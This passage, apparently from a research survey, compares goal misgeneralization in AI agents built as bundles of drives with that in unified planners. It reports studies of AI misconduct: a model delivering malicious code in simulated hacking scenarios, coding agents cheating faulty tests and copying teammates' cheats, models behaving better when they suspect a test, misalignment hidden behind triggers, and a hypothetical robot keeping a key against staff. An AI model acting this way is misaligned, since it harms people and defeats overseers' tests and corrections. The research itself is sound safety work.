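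One test of the two accounts would be to have Mythos 5 state that the attack would harm a real person, leave that statement in its summary, and let it continue. If Mythos 5 has a drive against harm that the hacking task normally leaves inactive, making the statement might activate it. A planner that gives harm no weight should attack as often as before.

To see how common such attacks are, AISI also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking scenarios, most of them several times:

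| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason the model gave for not completing an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
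| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 behaved equally well on this measure but gave different reasons, so they might behave differently if attacks were easier. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is harder to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it wrote that its tool results were fabricated.

Newer Claude models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. The newer models may have better aims, or they may have a drive to behave well when a situation looks like a test. In a study of separate incidents, Anthropic found that biased reasoning had decreased over time across its production models, but it couldn't find a single root cause for it in Mythos 5.

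### Cheating that spreads through a team

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave coding agents problems with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past the test. When working alone, 7 per cent of agents based on the model GPT-5.6-luna wrote such code anyway.

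Other agents worked in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, each labelled accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate cheat and have the work accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. The model's weights were the same throughout.

Part of the effect came from a sentence telling agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. With this sentence and no teammates, 30 of 68 agents cheated. In teams with an empty record and without the sentence, 4 of 68 agents did.

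Both accounts predict these results. A planner that wants its work accepted should cheat once it learns that cheating gets accepted. In a bundle of drives, signs of approval could trigger a drive to do whatever the group allows, or seeing working code could trigger a drive to copy it.

Cheats labelled as rejected offer a better comparison, because a planner pursuing acceptance should avoid them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read all the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a cheat in the record then cheated. This looks more like a drive to copy than a plan to gain acceptance. Copying a rejected cheat is weaker evidence of such a drive in experiments where the tests alone determined the labels, because honest code failed too and the agent had little to lose by cheating.

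The effect of warnings is also easier to explain with drives. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and repeated the rule, the number of agents that cheated fell from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. The agents already had the rule in their instructions, so the warning may have worked mainly by triggering a drive to follow it. A planner might still have taken the warning as a sign that someone was checking. When the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent cheated despite the warning.

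Vaid also tested whether cheating carried over to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated. The tendency therefore depended mostly on what was still in the conversation, as one would expect of a context-dependent drive. But a planner would show the same pattern if the notes left out what the first agent had learned about getting work accepted.

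Agents that cheated on one problem didn't always cheat on the next. In networks of 256 agents that saw their neighbours' code without any labels, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Not every model cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a cheat had been accepted. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain this. Working in a group therefore doesn't determine how an agent responds to its teammates, and different training might produce a drive to report faults in the same situation.

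The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar spread among agents writing mathematical proofs. One agent noticed that it could make a conjecture trivially true by redefining its symbols, and it saved the trick in its memory for future runs. The system automatically added accepted proofs to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The agent that discovered the trick seems to have been planning ahead, while those that found it in the library may only have copied something that had worked.

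## What each organization implies for goal misgeneralization

Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project with considerable skill. The cause could have been one wrong aim or a set of badly balanced drives. The difference matters to developers because it affects how far such an error spreads, how skilfully the agent acts on it and what further training can correct.

### Whether a bundle fits the formal definition

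Langosco and colleagues gave a formal definition of goal misgeneralization that seems to leave bundles of drives out, because it requires behaviour that looks goal-directed. An observer compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a system takes through a new environment. Either the system is an agent pursuing some reward $R$, or it is a device, which follows a fixed rule $d$ for responding to its inputs. The observer doesn't know which reward or which rule, so each explanation averages over all the candidates:

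$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

Here $\eta$ is how plausible each candidate seemed beforehand. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average. In a small grid, a policy that kept going to the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99 per cent probability of being an agent. The probability was 7 per cent for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started somewhere else.

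The comparison comes from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018), which applied it to a triangle moving among coloured balloons. In the paper, a device reacts only to the square ahead and its own last move. A triangle that turns whenever it meets a wall is better explained as a device, and one that heads straight for a balloon is better explained as an agent.

One path is a good test for bundles of drives. A triangle heads for one balloon, then changes course and goes to another. Each explanation of this path is scored by $-\ln p$, where a lower score means a better fit. An agent with a fixed goal scores 92.1, a device 64.5, and an agent that occasionally changes its goal 30.3. So the triangle counts as an agent if the observer allows for changes of goal, and as a device otherwise.

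The cup robot with three drives could therefore meet the definition. If its collecting drive triggers on windows, and it spends a morning driving from window to window before charging, it looks like an agent that rarely changes its goal. On a day when it shuttles back and forth in front of someone in a corridor, it looks more like a device, even though its collecting drive has the same fault. The robot doesn't need to plan to meet the definition, either. Orseau and colleagues point out that the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is purely reactive, yet "it wants to win" describes it far more briefly than a list of its weights.

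Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the division into agents and devices is restrictive, and that systems made of several agents don't fit it naturally. Shah and colleagues' definition is easier to apply to a bundle, because it doesn't require classifying the system as an agent or a device.

### Coins, colours and keys

The first demonstrations by Langosco and colleagues used altered versions of simple computer games. In CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

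Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (in 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the red line on the way). Its training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape. The preference came from the network and the training method, and in a later set of maze experiments shape usually mattered more.

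In the game of keys and chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always worth having. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys it already owned, which are displayed in a corner of the screen. Collecting keys had changed from a means of opening chests to an aim in itself. A planner that valued keys might also collect them all, but chasing pictures of keys looks more like a drive triggered by the sight of one.

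The training method used an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. In CoinRun, the critic gave high estimates near the wall at the end of a level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept moving right and went through it in all 114 trials. A single training run had therefore produced two different proxies. Only the actor chooses moves after training, but an agent that planned using the critic's estimates would have stopped at the wall.

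An agent can also cause the change in its environment that exposes its wrong aim. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when it should have been collecting apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes, which included periods without monsters, did not make this mistake.

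### How far a wrong aim reaches

These agents were competent, but the experiments don't establish whether they planned. The consequences of a wrong aim depend on that and on how many aims an agent has:

| | One aim, stored responses | One aim, predicted consequences | Several aims, stored responses | Several aims, predicted consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the aim goes wrong | All the responses serve a proxy | The score is a proxy | One drive triggers on a proxy | One drive plans towards a proxy |
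| Where it applies | Every situation with a stored response | Every situation | Wherever the trigger occurs | Wherever that drive has control |
| Competence | High in familiar situations, low elsewhere | High, even in new situations | High until something unfamiliar gets in the way | High while the drive has control |
| Long-range preparation | Only if it is among the responses | Yes | Only if training rewarded it | Yes, for that drive's aim |
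| What retraining repairs | The responses it revisits | Possibly everything, if it changes the score | That drive, if its trigger comes up | That drive, if it gets control during retraining |

Several planning drives can cause more trouble than the word "bundle" suggests. Suppose the cup robot's collecting drive plans routes to windows, using a model of the office that includes the robot's own avoidance drive. The collecting drive might shut a corridor door so that nobody can come within a metre and trigger the avoidance drive, which would take control from it. Simple drives would do this only if training had happened to reward shutting doors.

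A planner can keep a wrong aim through any amount of training if the training situations don't distinguish it from the right one. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers two aims for which the same actions are best in every training situation, but very different actions are best elsewhere. It proves that training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong aim if it accepts any capable agent that does as well as possible. The proof doesn't show how likely this is. It doesn't favour bundles either, since each drive can have its own pair of aims that training can't distinguish.

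Retraining may also add a new preference without removing the old one. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes. Most of the agents were trained in two stages, with one target object in each. Brown and Young then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects. Features that an agent had learned to seek in the first stage still attracted it after the second, even if the new target didn't have them.

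Their explanation is that training raises the value of the current target to a fixed level and divides the increase among its features. In a simplified form, if $v$ lists the value of each feature, $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the target and a 0 for the rest, and the fixed level is 10, training changes $v$ to

$$v + \frac{10 - \phi \cdot v}{\phi \cdot \phi}\,\phi$$

| Training | Value of red | Value of black | Value of cross shape |
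|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Red crosses, then black crosses | 5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Black crosses only | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The agent in the middle row has just been rewarded for finding black objects, but it still prefers a red ring to a black ring, by 5 to 2.5. Because it already valued crosses, it learned to value black only half as much as it would have from scratch. In the full model, features gain value at different rates, with shape usually faster than colour.

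A single ranking of the objects, fitted to some of the pairs, predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs. Drives that each vote for one feature would produce the same ranking as a unified planner, so this result doesn't show which of the two the agent has. The experiment also used only one type of network and one training run for each sequence of targets, so other agents might retain less from earlier targets after retraining.

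### Twenty drives and one planner

Suppose a robot has twenty drives. Each handles a twentieth of the situations the robot meets, and each has a 5 per cent chance of having learned a wrong aim, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one is wrong is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

but each wrong drive spoils only its own twentieth. A planner with a 5 per cent chance of a wrong aim is usually fine, and when it isn't, it goes wrong everywhere. On average, both robots act wrongly in 5 per cent of situations.

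The planner has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong in at least half of all situations, while the bundle's chance is about one in 90 million. If people can cope with a robot that misbehaves in one corridor but not throughout the building, the bundle is much safer. If any single wrong drive could cause a disaster, the planner is safer, because its chance of an error is 5 per cent, compared with 64 per cent for the bundle.

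The figure of one in 90 million assumes that the drives are independent. That is doubtful for a trained network, where drives can share detectors and a model of the world. If half of each drive's 5 per cent risk comes from a detector they all share, there is a 2.5 per cent chance that the detector is faulty and all twenty drives go wrong together. If the detector works, each drive has about a 2.6 per cent chance of a fault of its own, which keeps its total risk at 5 per cent.

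| Robot | At least one error | Wrong everywhere | Average share of situations spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent drives | 64% | Almost never | 5% |
| Twenty drives, half the risk shared | 42% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Twenty drives, all the risk shared | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| One planner | 5% | 5% | 5% |

If the drives in a bundle share half their risk, the bundle is half as likely as the planner to go wrong everywhere. So it is important to know how much risk the drives in real systems share.

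### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models provide some evidence. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on a narrow set of examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. Afterwards the model also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

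If the model had consisted of separate drives for coding, medicine and politics, training it on insecure code should have changed only its coding. One explanation is that a general character influences all the model's answers, and the training shifted that character. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) also cites an argument by Soligo and colleagues that training produces this broad misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to the task. Much of the risk seems to be shared among the twenty drives.

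The effect is far from uniform, however. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of examples and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. If $r$ is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, they measured the change as

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

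so that 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. They left out questions on the subject of the fine-tuning itself. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, although the fine-tuning method may simply have had little effect on the latter's unusual architecture.

Fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual eight-question test could still behave very differently. In a typical pair, the largest difference on any behaviour was 0.28, compared with about 0.07 expected by chance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. The unevenness in behaviour therefore seems to depend partly on structure already in the model.

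A set of drives with many shared parts would produce effects that spread this widely but unevenly. A unified planner with a new aim might too, since the same aim can lead to lying in one conversation and politeness in the next. But a unified planner does not easily explain why the effect comes and goes so readily. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect is very sensitive to minor properties of the training examples. A few good examples at first seemed to remove it, but largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. After the researchers matched the lengths, further training could switch the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned behaviour.

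### Misalignment that waits for a trigger

Mixing bad examples with many good ones does not always prevent the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish recipes, 20 per cent of the total, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual test questions, such as how to make money quickly. But 4.3 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the question was how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 8.7 per cent were misaligned when the prompt was a remark about being bored on a fishing trip.

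They found the same with insecure code. When 20 per cent of the examples were insecure code and the rest ordinary helpful conversation, fewer than 0.4 per cent of GPT-4o's answers to standard questions were misaligned. When the researchers asked for the answers as Python code, 22.3 per cent were misaligned.

Retraining afterwards worked better but did not remove all the misalignment. A model first trained only on insecure code passed the standard test after retraining on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. But when prompts included the request for Python, 0.41 per cent of its answers were still misaligned, about ten times the rate without the request.

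Dubiński and colleagues describe a more realistic case from 2025, in which Anthropic researchers studied models that had learned to cheat for reward during reinforcement learning and had become misaligned more generally. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests. But on tasks where the model acted as an agent, including coding, up to 70 per cent of the misalignment remained on some tests.

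A context-dependent drive explains both cases more simply than scheming does. A schemer might also behave well in chat because it recognized the tests, and misbehave when it had more power to act. But scheming doesn't explain the fish recipes well, because a planner hiding its aim from testers would have no reason to reveal it when somebody mentions fishing.

But only this drive's trigger is narrow. When a prompt was about fish or formatted like Python, the models gave harmful advice, expressed extreme views and lied about topics unrelated to their training. A drive can therefore be inactive in most situations and still affect almost everything the agent does when it is active. In the example of the twenty drives, each wrong drive spoiled a twentieth of situations in one particular way, but a drive like this one could cause any kind of damage within its twentieth.

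### Training against the wrong aim

More varied training prevented the errors with coins and shields, but developers can't always tell which variety they need. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way to find it automatically. The regret of a policy in some environment is the best possible reward there minus the reward the policy gets. Ordinary training maximizes average reward. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy whose worst regret is smallest:

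$$\min_\pi \max_\theta \big[V^*(\theta) - V^\pi(\theta)\big]$$

where $\theta$ is the environment, $V^*$ the best possible expected reward and $V^\pi$ the policy's.

Suppose the cups are away from the windows in 1 per cent of the cup robot's training offices, and the robot gets 1 point for finding the cups and 0 for failing. A robot that always goes to windows averages 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the maximum, it may well stop while the robot still does this. But the robot's regret in the unusual offices is 1, the highest possible. In minimax-regret training, a second program, the adversary, selects environments with high regret, so it keeps sending the robot to those offices until the robot learns to look for cups.

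Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can fail to correct a wrong goal when the environments that reveal it are rare enough. But a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also earns within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average on any mixture of the same environments. This guarantee applies to both bundles of drives and unified planners because it depends only on what the policy does.

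Practical methods only approximate this. In a maze where the cheese was usually in one corner, ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of levels to have the cheese elsewhere before the agent reliably went for it. All the regret-based methods worked with 1 per cent. The most advanced one worked with as few as one of these revealing levels in 100,000 when the researchers gave it the exact best score for each level. But in a version of keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best score from the agent's own past results. This happened because the agent so rarely did well in the revealing levels that its regret there looked small.

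The adversary would probably have an easier job with a planner, because any office that separates cups from windows exposes a planner's wrong aim, and correcting the aim there could correct it everywhere. With a bundle that has several wrong drives, the adversary would have to find a revealing environment for each. In both cases, the developers must be able to train the agent in those environments and reward it correctly.

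Another method is to ask a person what the reward was for. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) had an agent look at 50 new levels without any reward and form two guesses about its aim: reaching the coin or reaching the right-hand end. A person could then pick the correct one from two pictures. After further training on the chosen guess, the agent got the coin in 71.7 per cent of new levels, compared with 59.1 per cent for a standard agent and 55.5 per cent for a program that kept moving right. Correcting one aim this way takes little human effort, but twenty drives might need twenty such questions, and the agent would first have to notice that each drive's aim was ambiguous.

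Planners offer one more opportunity to catch a wrong target, because they consider a target before they act on it. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose their own targets, with an evaluator that can reject bad ones. An agent that better judges which targets it can reach is less likely to pursue a mistaken one. But the window robot can reach windows, so an evaluator that checked only whether a target was reachable would accept its wrong target.

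### Whether bundles are safer

The argument for bundles of drives is that their conflicts with people are local and predictable. If windows trigger the cup robot's collecting drive, its owners can close the blinds, and the robot won't plan a way around them. If its drives also switch off once satisfied, like those of a homeostatic agent, the robot will take only a limited amount.

One reply is that some bundles would seize power too. An optimal kludge, the bundle whose drives together earn the highest reward, could include a drive for gaining control. Drives that are harmless individually could also lead to seizing power when combined. Suppose the robot has borrowed a master key. Twenty of its drives each give 0.1 votes to keeping it, because locked doors get in the way of them all. A drive to obey the staff gives 1.0 to handing it back. The robot keeps the key by 2.0 votes to 1.0, although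 none of its drives is for power. Tyrrell's simulated animal walked until it died for much the same reason.

This reply is strongest for drives that plan, since they can infer that a key would be useful. Drives with only stored responses would favor the key only if training had rewarded keeping keys, or something very similar.

The other reply is that a conflict is predictable only to someone who knows the trigger. To have a 95 per cent chance of encountering a drive that controls one in 20 situations, a tester needs to try 59 random situations, or about 30,000 if the trigger occurs in only one in 10,000. Triggers can also be hard to guess. Dubiński and colleagues tried to stop GPT-4.1 from adopting the persona of Adolf Hitler, which it had learned from a small set of training examples. They added an instruction to those examples to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing, so that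 the user would seem to have asked for the persona. After this training, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler when given no instruction, but it often did when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

One revealing situation may be enough to expose a planner's goal, but a planner that aims to stay in use can behave well whenever it recognizes a test. A simple drive can't hide on purpose, but it may still go undetected if the agent also has a drive to behave well in tests.

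A bundle is therefore probably the safer organization if its drives are simple, share few parts and have known triggers. Today's language models don't fit that description well. They can plan, their behaviour on many subjects changes after narrow training, and their developers keep discovering triggers by accident. Dubiński and colleagues suggest testing models in as many contexts as possible, or using tools that search the training data for patterns likely to cause odd behaviour. But they doubt that wider testing would reliably find a trigger nobody had thought of.
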